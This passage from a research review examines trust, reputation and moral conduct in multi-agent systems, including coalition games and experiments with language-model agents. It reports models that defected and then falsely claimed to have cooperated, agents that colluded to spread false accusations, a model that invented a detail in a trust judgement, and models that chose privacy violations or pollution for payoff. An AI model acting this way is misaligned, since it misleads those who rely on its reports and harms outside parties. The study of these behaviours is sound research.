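2. The image is "improper", so A does not form the belief that B is ethically trustworthy.
3. Without that belief, giving B a load goes against responsibility.
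4. A has a moral rule that irresponsible acts are immoral, so giving B the load is immoral.
5. A's ethical principle rejects the act, and A looks for another haulier.

A's estimate of B's reliability, 0.75, plays no part in these steps. A better record of punctuality would not get B the job.

Trust can also change an agent's duties to others. Another of Boissier and colleagues' rules makes it immoral to behave dishonestly towards an agent one trusts to be honest. Judging is also an act, so an agent can consider it wrong to judge another on too few observations.

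However, a rule against dealing with untrusted agents can spread blame. If C passes a load on to B, C is irresponsible under A's blind judgement, even though C has hidden nothing and may never have seen inside B's trailers. The same happens under shunning. A can stop the spread by judging C on what C knew. Boissier and colleagues describe a similar case in which the Sheriff of Nottingham revises his judgement of Friar Tuck because Tuck has joined the Merry Men, although the Sheriff has not seen him do anything new.

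### A simulated asset market

Boissier and colleagues tested the images in a simulated market where agents traded currencies and company shares. An order book matched buyers with sellers. Some agents were "zero-intelligence" agents, which placed random orders to keep the market busy, and some of these dealt in only one asset. The others were ethical agents, which used the ethical judgment process to decide which trades to make.

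The ethical agents' desires came from a trading rule. An agent wanted to buy if the average price over the last 20 minutes was above the average over the last 40, and to sell otherwise. When the price moved more than two standard deviations from its average, the agent reversed the rule.

The agents judged the morality of a trade from facts about the company, such as whether it ran nuclear power plants or held a label for meeting an international standard. Trading a labelled company's shares supported environmental reporting, which the agents treated as part of a broader value, the environment. Trading a nuclear producer's shares went against promoting renewable energy. An agent could find the same trade both moral and immoral, so it also needed ethical principles. Both principles required a trade to be possible and desired, but one also required it to be moral, while the more lenient one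 required only that it not be immoral.

After each completed trade, the agents received a message and updated their images of the two traders involved. Every act had the same weight. When an agent's image of a trader crossed a set threshold, the agent changed its belief about whether it trusted that trader.

The published results show how one judge scored the other agents, which included three groups of ethical agents with different ideas of what is good. Agents that shared the same ethics received similar scores. Random traders that dealt only in assets the judge approved of stayed at 1.0, and those that dealt only in assets it condemned stayed at 0.0. The other agents' scores moved slowly towards levels that reflected their behaviour.

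The formula therefore works as intended, but the perfect scores can mislead. An agent that places random orders has no ethics, yet it got the highest possible image because somebody had assigned it to the right shares. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that their model judges whether behaviour conforms to an ethics and ignores the agent's intentions. A judge that relied on this image would wrongly expect the random trader to keep behaving well after being assigned to other shares.

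The test also left out the step that matters most to A, choosing partners by their scores. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* presents the same kind of market as an illustration of agents that use trust to cooperate, but the results in the project's report cover only the scores and do not show that agents which relied on them found better partners, avoided harm or earned more. No trader tried to manipulate its image, and every judge saw every trade, whereas B's customers see only a form.

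The judges also did not share their images of other agents. Sharing images would be harder than sharing delivery records, because a witness's verdict depends on the witness's ethics. If witness W reports that agent D is "improper", agent A needs to know whether D hid acid or only traded shares that W dislikes. Witnesses would do better to report what D did and let A judge it.

Boissier and colleagues did not compare the scores with human judgement, which is a serious gap by Bonnet's own standard. Bonnet describes programmed ethics as a simulation of ethics, and leaves people who observe the models and their decisions to judge whether these are ethically sound. In 2023 Chaput and colleagues, who include Olivier Boissier, still described a trust indicator based on ethical judgement as a possible long-term objective. They also object that a fixed base of rules cannot adapt when a society's views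 on what is ethical change.

### Coalitions whose members have different standards

The other half of the ETHICAA work concerns which coalitions agents form. In an ordinary hedonic game, one standard of stability, such as Nash stability, applies to every agent. Vallée and Bonnet, in *Hedonic coalition games with multiple solution concepts*, object that this assumes all agents behave alike. In their model, each agent has its own standard, and a coalition structure is "consensually stable" if it meets every agent's standard.

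Boissier and colleagues give an example with three agents:

| Agent | Ranking of coalitions, best first | Accepts a structure if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | With 2; alone; all three; with 3 | It would not rather move by itself to another coalition or stand alone (the Nash standard) |
| 2 | With 3; all three; with 1; alone | It is at least as well off as it would be alone |
| 3 | With 2; all three; alone; with 1 | No other structure would be better for it and at least as good for everybody else (the Pareto standard) |

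Two of the five possible structures pass:

| Structure | Agent 1 accepts | Agent 2 accepts | Agent 3 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | No | Yes | No |
| 2 with 3, 1 alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 with 3, 2 alone | No | Yes | No |
| 1 with 2, 3 alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone alone | No | Yes | No |

When agents 1 and 2 work as a pair, agent 3 would like to work with agent 2. Agent 3 accepts being alone because any structure better for it would take agent 1 out of agent 1's favourite coalition. If all three agents used the Nash standard, agent 2 would leave agent 1 to join agent 3, and the only stable structure would pair agents 2 and 3.

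Boissier and colleagues also generated 1,000 random games for each number of agents from three to seven. Seven agents can form 877 coalition structures. In the seven-agent games, an average of 0.05 structures per game were Nash-stable, while 6.05 met every agent's own standard.

The comparison overstates how much individual standards help. Nash stability is one of the strictest standards, and some agents had drawn much looser ones. If every agent had used the Pareto standard, an average of 172 structures would have passed. The average of 6.05 also covers a wide spread. Only about 40% of the seven-agent games had any consensually stable structure, and those games must have averaged about 15. With three agents, about 80% of games had at least one.

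A coalition structure can meet every agent's standard even when all of them would prefer a different one. In another of their examples, agents 1 and 2 are a pair and agent 3 is alone, although all three would prefer to work together. Agent 3 accepts this because it only asks to be as well off as it would be alone. Agent 1 considers only moves it can make by itself, and none of those would help. Agent 2 would like to leave, but its standard requires agent 1's consent, which agent 1 would refuse. The coalition of all three is also stable, so a program that stops at the first stable structure it finds could miss the better one.

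Some games have no solution, so Boissier and colleagues let each agent rank several standards. An agent that settles for its second choice makes one concession. The program looks for the coalition structure that minimizes the concessions of the agent that concedes most, then those of the next, and so on. In the first three-agent game, they gave each agent a ranking of eight standards. When agents 2 and 3 are together, agent 1 gets its second choice and the others get their first. When agents 1 and 2 are together, agent 2 gets its fifth choice, so the program ranks the first grouping higher.

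Of 10,000 random games with five agents, about 60% needed no concessions, and another 31% needed a single concession by one agent. Real agents' preferences are not random, though. If every haulier wants the same partner, much larger concessions may be necessary.

### Liberty, altruism and hedonism as rules for moving

Boissier and colleagues represent values using standards of stability, each of which amounts to a rule about which moves an agent wants to make. A move takes one or more agents out of their current coalitions to form a new one. The rule can refer to the agent itself, the agents it joins and the agents it leaves behind.

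| Value | The agent wants a move if |
|---|---|
| Selfishness | It moves by itself and prefers the new coalition |
| Liberty | Nobody that it joins or leaves is worse off |
| Altruism | It moves by itself, at least one other agent gains and no other agent loses |
| Hedonism | It gains, and so does everybody that it joins or leaves |

The rule for liberty comes from the principle, found in John Stuart Mill and the French Declaration of 1789, that people may do what does not harm others. The rule for altruism draws on Auguste Comte's idea of living for others. The rule for hedonism follows Nicolas Chamfort's maxim to enjoy oneself and give enjoyment without harming anybody. A structure is stable when no agent's value gives it a reason to move.

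Vallée, Bonnet and de Swarte (2018), in *Modélisation de valeurs humaines*, illustrate the rules with four people who share cars. Alice follows liberty, Bob hedonism, Charles selfishness and David altruism. Suppose that Alice drives alone and the other three share a car. Two people now want to move:

- Charles would rather travel with Alice, so he leaves. Bob would be worse off without him, but a selfish agent ignores that.
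- David likes this car best of all. But Bob and Charles would both rather travel without him, so his altruism tells him to get out and drive alone.

If Charles moves first, Alice travels with Charles and Bob with David, and nobody moves again. Bob would like to join Alice and Charles, but Charles would rather have Alice to himself, and Bob's hedonism requires that everybody gains from a move. David stays because Bob would be worse off alone. Alice cannot leave without harming Charles.

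Some values can leave a group without any stable structure. Suppose agent 1 wants to work with agent 2, who would rather be alone. If both are altruists, agent 2 joins to please agent 1, then agent 1 leaves to please agent 2, and so on forever. The same happens under liberty, and under selfishness, as with the strong and weak agents in Guo and colleagues' example.

Two hedonists would stay wherever they were. A group of hedonists always has a stable structure, because each move makes some agents better off and none worse off, so the moves can never lead back to an earlier structure.

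Boissier and colleagues also wrongly state that every Nash-stable structure is stable for hedonists. Suppose three agents would each most like to work as a trio, but would rather be alone than in a pair. If they all start alone, none gains by joining one of the others, so the structure is Nash-stable. Hedonists would still leave it, because all three gain if they form the trio together.

### Virtues or only preferences?

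These rules can conflict with what an agent prefers, which is one reason to see them as more than preferences. David ranks the shared car first and still gets out. A single ranking of coalitions could not show both what he wants for himself and how much other people's wishes count under his rule.

These rules fall short of virtues, though. Cointe and colleagues describe virtue ethics as both thinking and acting according to values such as wisdom and justice, and the rules cover only acting. Vallée and colleagues leave motives out of their model because each game is a single situation with no future. An agent that gave way to collect a favour later would therefore pass the test for altruism. Agents that can rank standards and make concessions can also trade away their values, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a settled character.

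Another problem with the rule for liberty is that the model treats every permitted move as one the agent wants, whereas Mill's principle only covers what people may do. As a result, agent 2 joins a partner it would rather avoid. If the rule also required the agent to prefer the new coalition, it would become what Boissier and colleagues call weak hedonism, in which an agent pursues its own preferences without making others worse off. Weak hedonism is closer to what most people mean by liberty.

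The most serious problem for A is that the rules count every partner's preferences equally, whatever that partner has done. Suppose A and B work as a pair, and A learns about the hidden cargo. A would now rather work alone, but B would be worse off without A. Liberty, altruism and hedonism all require A to stay, and only selfishness lets A leave. The rules also leave out the dock workers, as payoff tables do. Woodgate (2025) argues in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* that agents making ethical decisions should consider the needs of different stakeholders, but these rules cover only the agents whose coalitions change or, for altruism, the other players.

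Weaker consent rules would solve part of the problem. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe study hedonic games in which a move can require the consent of only a majority instead of everyone. In a coalition of four, B could then no longer stop A from leaving if C and D consented. In a pair, only B's consent is needed, so B can still block the move.

The ethical image could fill this gap, but Boissier and colleagues developed their images and coalition games separately, and they name combining them as the main task for future work. One simple combination would be to ignore the objections of any partner whose image is "improper". A could then leave B under liberty or hedonism, much as simple standing lets an agent refuse a bad recipient without losing its good reputation. But an honest agent with a mistaken image would then lose its say as well as its reputation. If A blindly judged C for carrying acid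 that C believed to be machine parts, A could leave C and count the move as virtuous.

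## Reputation among language-model agents

A self-interested agent can benefit from helping strangers if other agents check its reputation and treat it accordingly. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about reputation, so agents built on them might do this without a programmed assessment rule. Researchers disagree on how well it works. In one of two papers from the same 2026 machine-learning conference, most models cooperated nearly all the time once they could gossip, but in the other, reputation recovered less than a third of the possible gains from cooperation.

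*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early test in which successive generations of agents played a version of the donation game. Every agent in a run used the same model. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. Results for Gemini 1.5 Flash varied widely, and in several runs cooperation rose before it crashed. When agents could also spend resources to punish each other, Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters and ended up with fewer resources, whereas Claude agents almost never punished.

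Zhu and colleagues later pointed out that the game in this design had a fixed end, so a purely self-interested agent had no reason to cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added in *CoopEval* that each model interacted only with copies of itself.

### Agents that rate and drop their partners

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet, in which agents form and use reputations through prompts alone, with no formula. It works as follows:

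1. After each meeting, an agent writes an evaluation of its partner and another of itself. Each has a short description, such as "too self-centered", and a score from −1 to 1. At later meetings it revises what it wrote.
2. If it is pleased or displeased with the partner, it can gossip to another agent, which then updates its own evaluation of the absent one.
3. Each agent decides whether to keep the other as a contact. A listener can drop a contact because of gossip, but it cannot add an agent it has never met.

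The main tests used 20 agents based on GPT-4o mini, some prompted to be prosocial and others to be self-interested. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments in which a trustee could break its promise to share the returns. The table shows how often they cooperated at the end of the runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
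|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Evaluations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no evaluations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperative agents formed dense clusters and cut off the defectors, but gossip added only two to four percentage points to what evaluations achieved without it. Ren and colleagues call the evaluations reputations, but each agent keeps its own, so they are images in Conte and Paolucci's sense. Agents could remember who had cheated them and avoid those partners. The experiment is therefore good evidence that direct experience and choice of partners support cooperation, but weak evidence that reputation does so among strangers. Gossip may have mattered so little partly because about 90% of it was positive, so it rarely warned agents about defectors.

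It also isn't clear how the evaluations affected behavior. An agent that has to evaluate itself after every meeting may behave better simply because its prompt repeatedly mentions its reputation. Ren and colleagues removed self-evaluations and evaluations of others at the same time, so their results don't show the separate effect of each.

### Trust judgements in words

Written evaluations could preserve distinctions that a single score hides, such as whether a partner failed because it was unable or unwilling. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models can draw these distinctions. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 9B to judge trust by willingness, competence and safety, using a prompt based on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory.

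The models read five successive conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. In the fourth, the student has missed a second deadline and never asked for help. GPT-4o judged that trust in the student's competence had become fragile, but that both sides were still willing to make the relationship work and the student still had a supportive supervisor. An agent needs to make this kind of assessment when another agent is late.

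After the first conversation, GPT-4o also listed a clear methodology among the professor's requests, although the professor had never mentioned it. The study is a small pilot built around one fictional relationship, but this kind of error matters more when agents share their judgements. If agent A invents a detail about agent B and puts it in a public message, agents that have never met B may act on it.

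### Gossip in five tones

In ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), a system by Zhu and colleagues, no two agents meet twice, so an agent can learn about a new partner only from others. The agents play the donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 unit to give the recipient 5. After each round, the recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message about the donor of up to 150 words. The message goes into a permanent log that every agent can read before it acts. If C refuses to help B, for example, B might choose "criticism" and warn the others about C.

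The prompts told agents to care only about their own long-run payoff. They did not tell agents to cooperate or protect their reputations, but did mention that messages might affect how others treated an agent later. The "endless" version's prompt said that rounds would continue indefinitely, although each run stopped after 36.

All the agents in a group used the same model. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. A purely self-interested agent should refuse to help in the first, fourth and fifth columns of results. In the fifth, each round's payoff counts for a tenth as much as the previous round's, below the c/b threshold of 0.2.

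| Model | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Endless, gossip, no game-theory hints | Known end, gossip | Endless, gossip, future worth little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 98% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 91% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 58% | 54% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 46% | 0% | 52% |
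| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 100% | 2% | 1% |

Six of the eight models never helped without gossip, and with it all of them helped at least 60% of the time. The main prompts also contained hints on how to find an equilibrium. Removing these only lowered the average from 86% to 83%, though some individual models changed a lot. Results also differed widely between runs, with a standard error of 22 points for Gemini and 24 for Qwen, so the order of the models in the middle of the ranking is unreliable.

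The other columns show which models were responding to incentives. DeepSeek in reasoning mode and o4-mini almost always helped when a good reputation could benefit them and almost never when it could not. GPT-4o mini nearly always helped when there was gossip, even if the game had a known end, so its 99% helping rate doesn't show that it was responding to the value of a reputation. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning cooperate more strategically. The clearest test is DeepSeek-V3.1, which they ran in both chat and reasoning modes. The two modes behaved similarly, except that chat mode still helped 27% of the time when future payoffs counted for little.

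Nine agents can form only 36 different pairs, so a game in which no pair meets twice must end. The prompt didn't give the group's size, but an agent that counted the names in the log could have worked out that the end was near. Each agent made only four decisions as a donor, which is a short test of whether cooperation lasts.

Gossip was less effective when both partners chose at the same time, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In such games, cooperation averaged 65% with the hints and 56% without them. With the hints, Gemini's cooperation rate was only 23% and Llama's was 17%.

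Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market in which six sellers chose the quality of their goods and six buyers posted reviews. With DeepSeek in reasoning mode, the share of high-quality goods rose from 11% without reviews to 99% with them. With GPT-4o mini, which gave freely in the donation game, the share rose only from 0% to 13%, and the agents' total earnings did not improve.

These results concern models that had already learned what gossip is for. According to Lin and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues ask whether talk can coordinate agents that are already capable, whereas the agent in Lin and colleagues' own study had to learn the value of a reputation from its payoffs.

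### Defectors, liars and one-digit reports

Agents in ALIGN can write any message they like, and some messages were false even without an attacker. In one, a Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. In another, a Qwen agent that had received help announced that the donor had defected and advised everyone to stop helping him. Most groups kept cooperating despite such errors.

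Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always defected and never posted a message. The more the other agents dealt with it, the less they helped it and the more they criticised it. This is reassuring, although a lone defector with no allies is the easiest kind of cheat to detect.

A harder test used two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and accused honest agents of defecting. With most of the models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the colluders. The honest agents compared the public messages with their own experience and discounted the accusations. This defence depends on honest agents outnumbering the liars, so it could fail in a public registry full of Sybil accounts.

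Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents were not told which digit meant "good", as expected, since the digit then carried no information. Even when they were told, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages. These agents could tell from a "1" that somebody had helped, which suggests that the models also respond to the reasons stated in the full messages, or to the warning of what will happen to defectors.

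In a further test, donors could report on themselves. Strong reasoning models mostly cooperated and told the truth. Some weaker models defected and claimed to have cooperated, which eventually lowered their own payoffs.

### Records, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with other ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They prompted each model to maximise its own points, and the six models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

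The models played four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. The public goods game has three players and multiplies their contributions by 1.5. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

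Tewolde and colleagues changed these games in five ways:

- **Repeated play.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see each other's moves from the last three rounds.
- **Simple records.** Players get new partners every round and see what their current partner did, and earned, in its last three rounds.
- **Fuller records.** Players also see what the partner's earlier partners had done before they met it, and so on back through the three rounds.
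- **Mediators.** Players can let a third party move for them, under a plan that everyone knows in advance.
- **Contracts.** Players can sign an agreement that attaches payments to particular moves. It takes effect only if everyone signs.

The players proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on which one to use. Suppose A and C face the prisoner's dilemma, and the winning mediator cooperates for both if both delegate but defects for a player who delegates alone. If C delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting independently. If C does not delegate, A gets the same from delegating as from defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and sometimes better.

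A contract can make the choice even simpler. If it requires each player to pay the other 2 for cooperating, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever C does. The payments cancel out when both cooperate.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Average |
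|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Simple records | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Fuller records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Repeated play | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without any mechanism, the five newer models defected almost every time, while GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Records helped a good deal in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but not at all in the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, the two players' payoffs add up to 20 whenever the first player invests and to 8 whenever it does not, so the score of 0.67 reflects how often players invested and doesn't measure whether their partners shared the returns.

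Contracts did best partly because one good proposal was enough. Players nearly always signed the winning contract, and the right move was then obvious. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator even when doing so was clearly in their interest. In some cases GPT-4o identified the best move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

A contract can also leave a player worse off, even if it raises the total. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.64, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because it collected payments from others. Claude's results varied greatly between runs, but they suggest that an agent takes a risk by signing whatever contract most players approve.

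Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users started with equal shares of each model and gradually switched to the ones that earned the most. With no mechanism, the average score fell to 0.02. It rose to 0.99 with repeated play and to almost exactly 1 with mediators or contracts. They could not include reputation in this calculation because partners changed every round.

Contracts and mediators need an authority that can enforce them. For hauliers that agree on prices and delivery dates, this might be a court, an escrow service or a program on a blockchain. Reputation and repeated play need no such authority, so it is fairer to compare reputation with repeated play, but reputation still performs much worse.

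### Why the records helped so little

In theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove this for each of them except simple records, for which they prove a weaker result that relies on threats agents might not want to carry out. Their proof for fuller records uses a rule like simple standing and requires agents to see the whole history. The agents in the experiment saw only three rounds, and Tewolde and colleagues prove only the weaker result for records that short.

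The agents were good at punishing defection but poor at rewarding cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, and they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. An automated check of the agents' written reasoning found that they almost never mentioned reciprocating cooperation and expressed uncertainty about the other player's intentions in 58% of cases.

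The agents' seemingly irrational preference for strangers over proven cooperators rests on a comparison that isn't quite fair. All the agents started together, so only first-round partners had no record. By later rounds, many agents had already met defectors and may have become warier of everyone. A better test would introduce newcomers into a group that was already playing.

The claim that fuller records do more harm than good is also weakly supported. Tewolde and colleagues tested five combinations of record length and chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. Simple records did better in three and fuller records in two. Fuller records scored lowest in the main setting, at 0.36, compared with 0.41 to 0.54 in the other four.

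### Comparing the two designs

The headline figures, 60% to 100% for gossip and 0.32 for records, overstate the disagreement, because 0.32 is an average over four games, two of which are hard for these models even with repeated play. The prisoner's dilemma results are more comparable. In CoopEval's version, each cooperative move adds 1 point to the pair's total, so a score of 0.41 means that agents cooperated 41% of the time. In ALIGN's version, they cooperated 65% of the time, or 56% without the hints. The gap is 15 to 24 percentage points, and the designs differ in many ways that could account for it.

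| | ALIGN | CoopEval |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon given to agents | Endless, with each payoff worth 99% of the one before | 80% chance of another round |
| History shown | All public messages, plus the agent's own memories | The last three rounds |
| Form of the history | Opinions in words, sometimes false | Accurate moves and payoffs |
| Group | Copies of one model | Six models mixed together |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cost of cooperating, benefit to partner | 1 and 5 | 1 and 2 |
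| Names of the moves | "Cooperate" and "defect" | Neutral codes |

A longer time horizon encourages cooperation in ALIGN. In the donation game, average cooperation falls from 86% to 66% when each payoff is worth only half as much as the one before. But in CoopEval, with simple records, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 54% to 32%. The models were not responding to the horizon as theory predicts, so a longer one might not have helped them.

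The stakes of defecting don't explain much on their own about how often models cooperate. In both ALIGN's and CoopEval's versions of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 point by defecting once. In ALIGN, it then loses 4 points a round if every later partner punishes it, which adds up to 396 points after discounting. In CoopEval, the defection disappears from view after three rounds, so the expected loss may be as little as 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points. In CoopEval's traveler's dilemma, an agent gains 1 point by undercutting a partner and risks losing 5.9. That is a stronger reason to cooperate than in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, yet the models cooperated least in the traveler's dilemma.

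ALIGN's agents read longer histories and cooperated more, but in CoopEval the shortest records gave better results than the main setting. Longer histories therefore seem unlikely to explain the higher cooperation in ALIGN, unless agents find a history easier to use as opinions than as a list of moves.

A message such as "withhold cooperation from Jack" is an instruction, whereas a list of moves leaves each reader to judge whether a defection was justified, and two readers may disagree. Cooperation fell when Zhu and colleagues replaced messages with digits, which suggests that words help. But the digits were still witness reports, so nobody has compared words with accurate records with all else equal.

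Agents in a group of identical models are likely to interpret a record the same way. In a mixed group, some agents defect in the first round, and others then defect in response. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few such agents could make outcomes worse for everyone. Their results for repeated play support this, since the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 once the mix had shifted towards higher-scoring agents. That increase is larger than the gap between the two studies.

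The names of the moves could also matter, because "cooperate" sounds like the right thing to do. They cannot be the whole explanation, since six of ALIGN's eight models never cooperated in either game when playing without gossip, even though the moves had the same names. The difference in models is another possible cause, as no model appears in both studies.

The mix of models and the use of words seem the most likely causes. If the mix is the main cause, ALIGN's results are too optimistic for an open market, where A will meet agents running on many different models. If words matter more, a builder could easily improve a registry by asking clients to explain their ratings.

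### An experiment that would decide

One experiment could separate these two explanations. It would use the same models, payoffs and neutral names throughout, with an 80% chance of another round, and vary only two things:

| | Accurate records of moves | Messages from witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies of one model** | Close to 60% if mixing was the problem | Close to ALIGN |
| **Several models together** | Close to CoopEval | Close to 60% if words were the solution |

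Both histories should cover the same three rounds, so that differences in length don't affect the results. If cooperation stayed near 40% in all four conditions, something else would have to explain that rate, such as the stakes or the names of the moves.

The experiment would need many more runs than either study used. In ALIGN, five runs with Gemini gave a standard error of 22 points. Reducing the error to about 5 points for a model this variable would take roughly 100 runs. That is affordable with small models, since a run of Vallinder and Hughes's experiment cost $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

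*SODE* (2026) describes a way to find out which part of reputation fails, using single-round games to measure two skills separately. To test whether an agent responds to other agents' reputations, it compares how often the agent cooperates with partners who have high, medium and low scores. To test whether the agent protects its own reputation, it varies whether others can see what the agent does. An agent could easily have one skill without the other. In CoopEval, for example, agents clearly reacted to a partner's defection, but many defected in the first round of the public goods and traveler's games, when they had a clean record to protect.

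The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from late 2025, and the models companies use now may cooperate at different rates. Without any mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of CoopEval's games, while the newer models almost never did, so builders should rerun the test on the models their agents will interact with.

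## Moral conduct of language-model agents under temptation and in groups

A language-model agent that helps others when its reputation is at stake may behave differently when doing the right thing just means giving something up. Asking the model about ethics won't show whether it does, because a model can condemn an act and then commit it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) calls this the judgment-action gap and measures it by presenting each scenario twice. The model first judges the act as an observer. Then it is placed in the same situation as the agent and must choose an action, which the program logs.

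*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses a simpler pair of questions, "Is it right to report?" and "Do you report?" The answer to the second is still only a statement of intention. In the freight case, A's owner could compare a model's judgement with its behaviour by asking it whether a haulier may hide drums of acid, then giving it a late load, a blank cargo form and a bonus for punctuality. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the gap between judgement and behaviour widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents, and models that do well on tests of moral judgement can still act destructively under social pressure or conflicting goals.

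### When the right choice costs money

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* tests conduct with MoralSim, a set of repeated two-player games in which the moral choice always costs the agent something. The games are the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, each in a neutral version and three moral ones:

- **Contractual reporting.** Two business partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings truthfully, and each can misreport.
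- **Privacy protection.** Two rival firms develop language models, and each can gain by neglecting users' privacy.
- **Green production.** Two rival firms make a household cleaner, and each can save money by harming the environment.

In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, two firms compete for 100 new users each month. If both respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that firm gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, a watchdog notices, the market shrinks to 60 users, and each firm gets 30.

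The agent played against a program that either always cooperated or always defected. In half of the settings, the game could end early if the agent earned too little. The prompts gave the agent no goal. The table shows how often the agent made the moral choice or, in the public goods game, what share of its money it contributed. The last column covers the rounds in which a wrong move could end the game.

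| Model | Moral choices, neutral version | Moral choices, moral versions | Risky rounds survived, moral versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 76% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 49% | 72% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 99% |
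| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% | 100% |

All nine models behaved better when the story had moral content, but none behaved morally throughout. All were less moral when the game could end early. Rewording the prompts changed scores by only about two percentage points on average in the two models tested this way, so wording is unlikely to explain the differences.

The ranking is harder to interpret because half the opponents always defected. An agent that copied its opponent's last move would therefore score about 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to this pattern, matching the opponent's previous move 76% of the time, and the type of opponent predicted its choices better than any other factor. It ranks below GPT-4o mini partly because it stopped cooperating with opponents that defected. That seems reasonable when a business partner lies about its earnings, but a rival's pollution is a poor excuse for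 polluting a river.

Most models behaved best in the contract game, where the victim is the other player, and worst in the privacy game, where the victims are users who take no part. One possible reason is that the players are partners in the contract game but competitors in the other two. Whatever the reason, the result is a bad sign for outsiders such as the dock workers who unload B's trailers.

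MoralSim shows that incentives strongly affect these models' behavior, but it doesn't measure the judgment-action gap, because nobody asked the models which choice was right. A model that violated privacy may have judged it wrong and done it anyway, or may not have considered whether it was wrong. The models date from 2025 or earlier and did not receive the extra training with moral rewards that Tennant and colleagues gave their small model.

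### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

Two of MoralSim's three lowest scorers were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a public goods game played by seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6.

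Before contributing, each agent also chose between two groups. In one, members could spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away. An agent in a full group of seven saved about 15 tokens by contributing nothing, but it would have lost 18 if each of the other six had spent one token to punish it.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributed 5 or less | Joined the group with sanctions | Runs |
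|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 5 |
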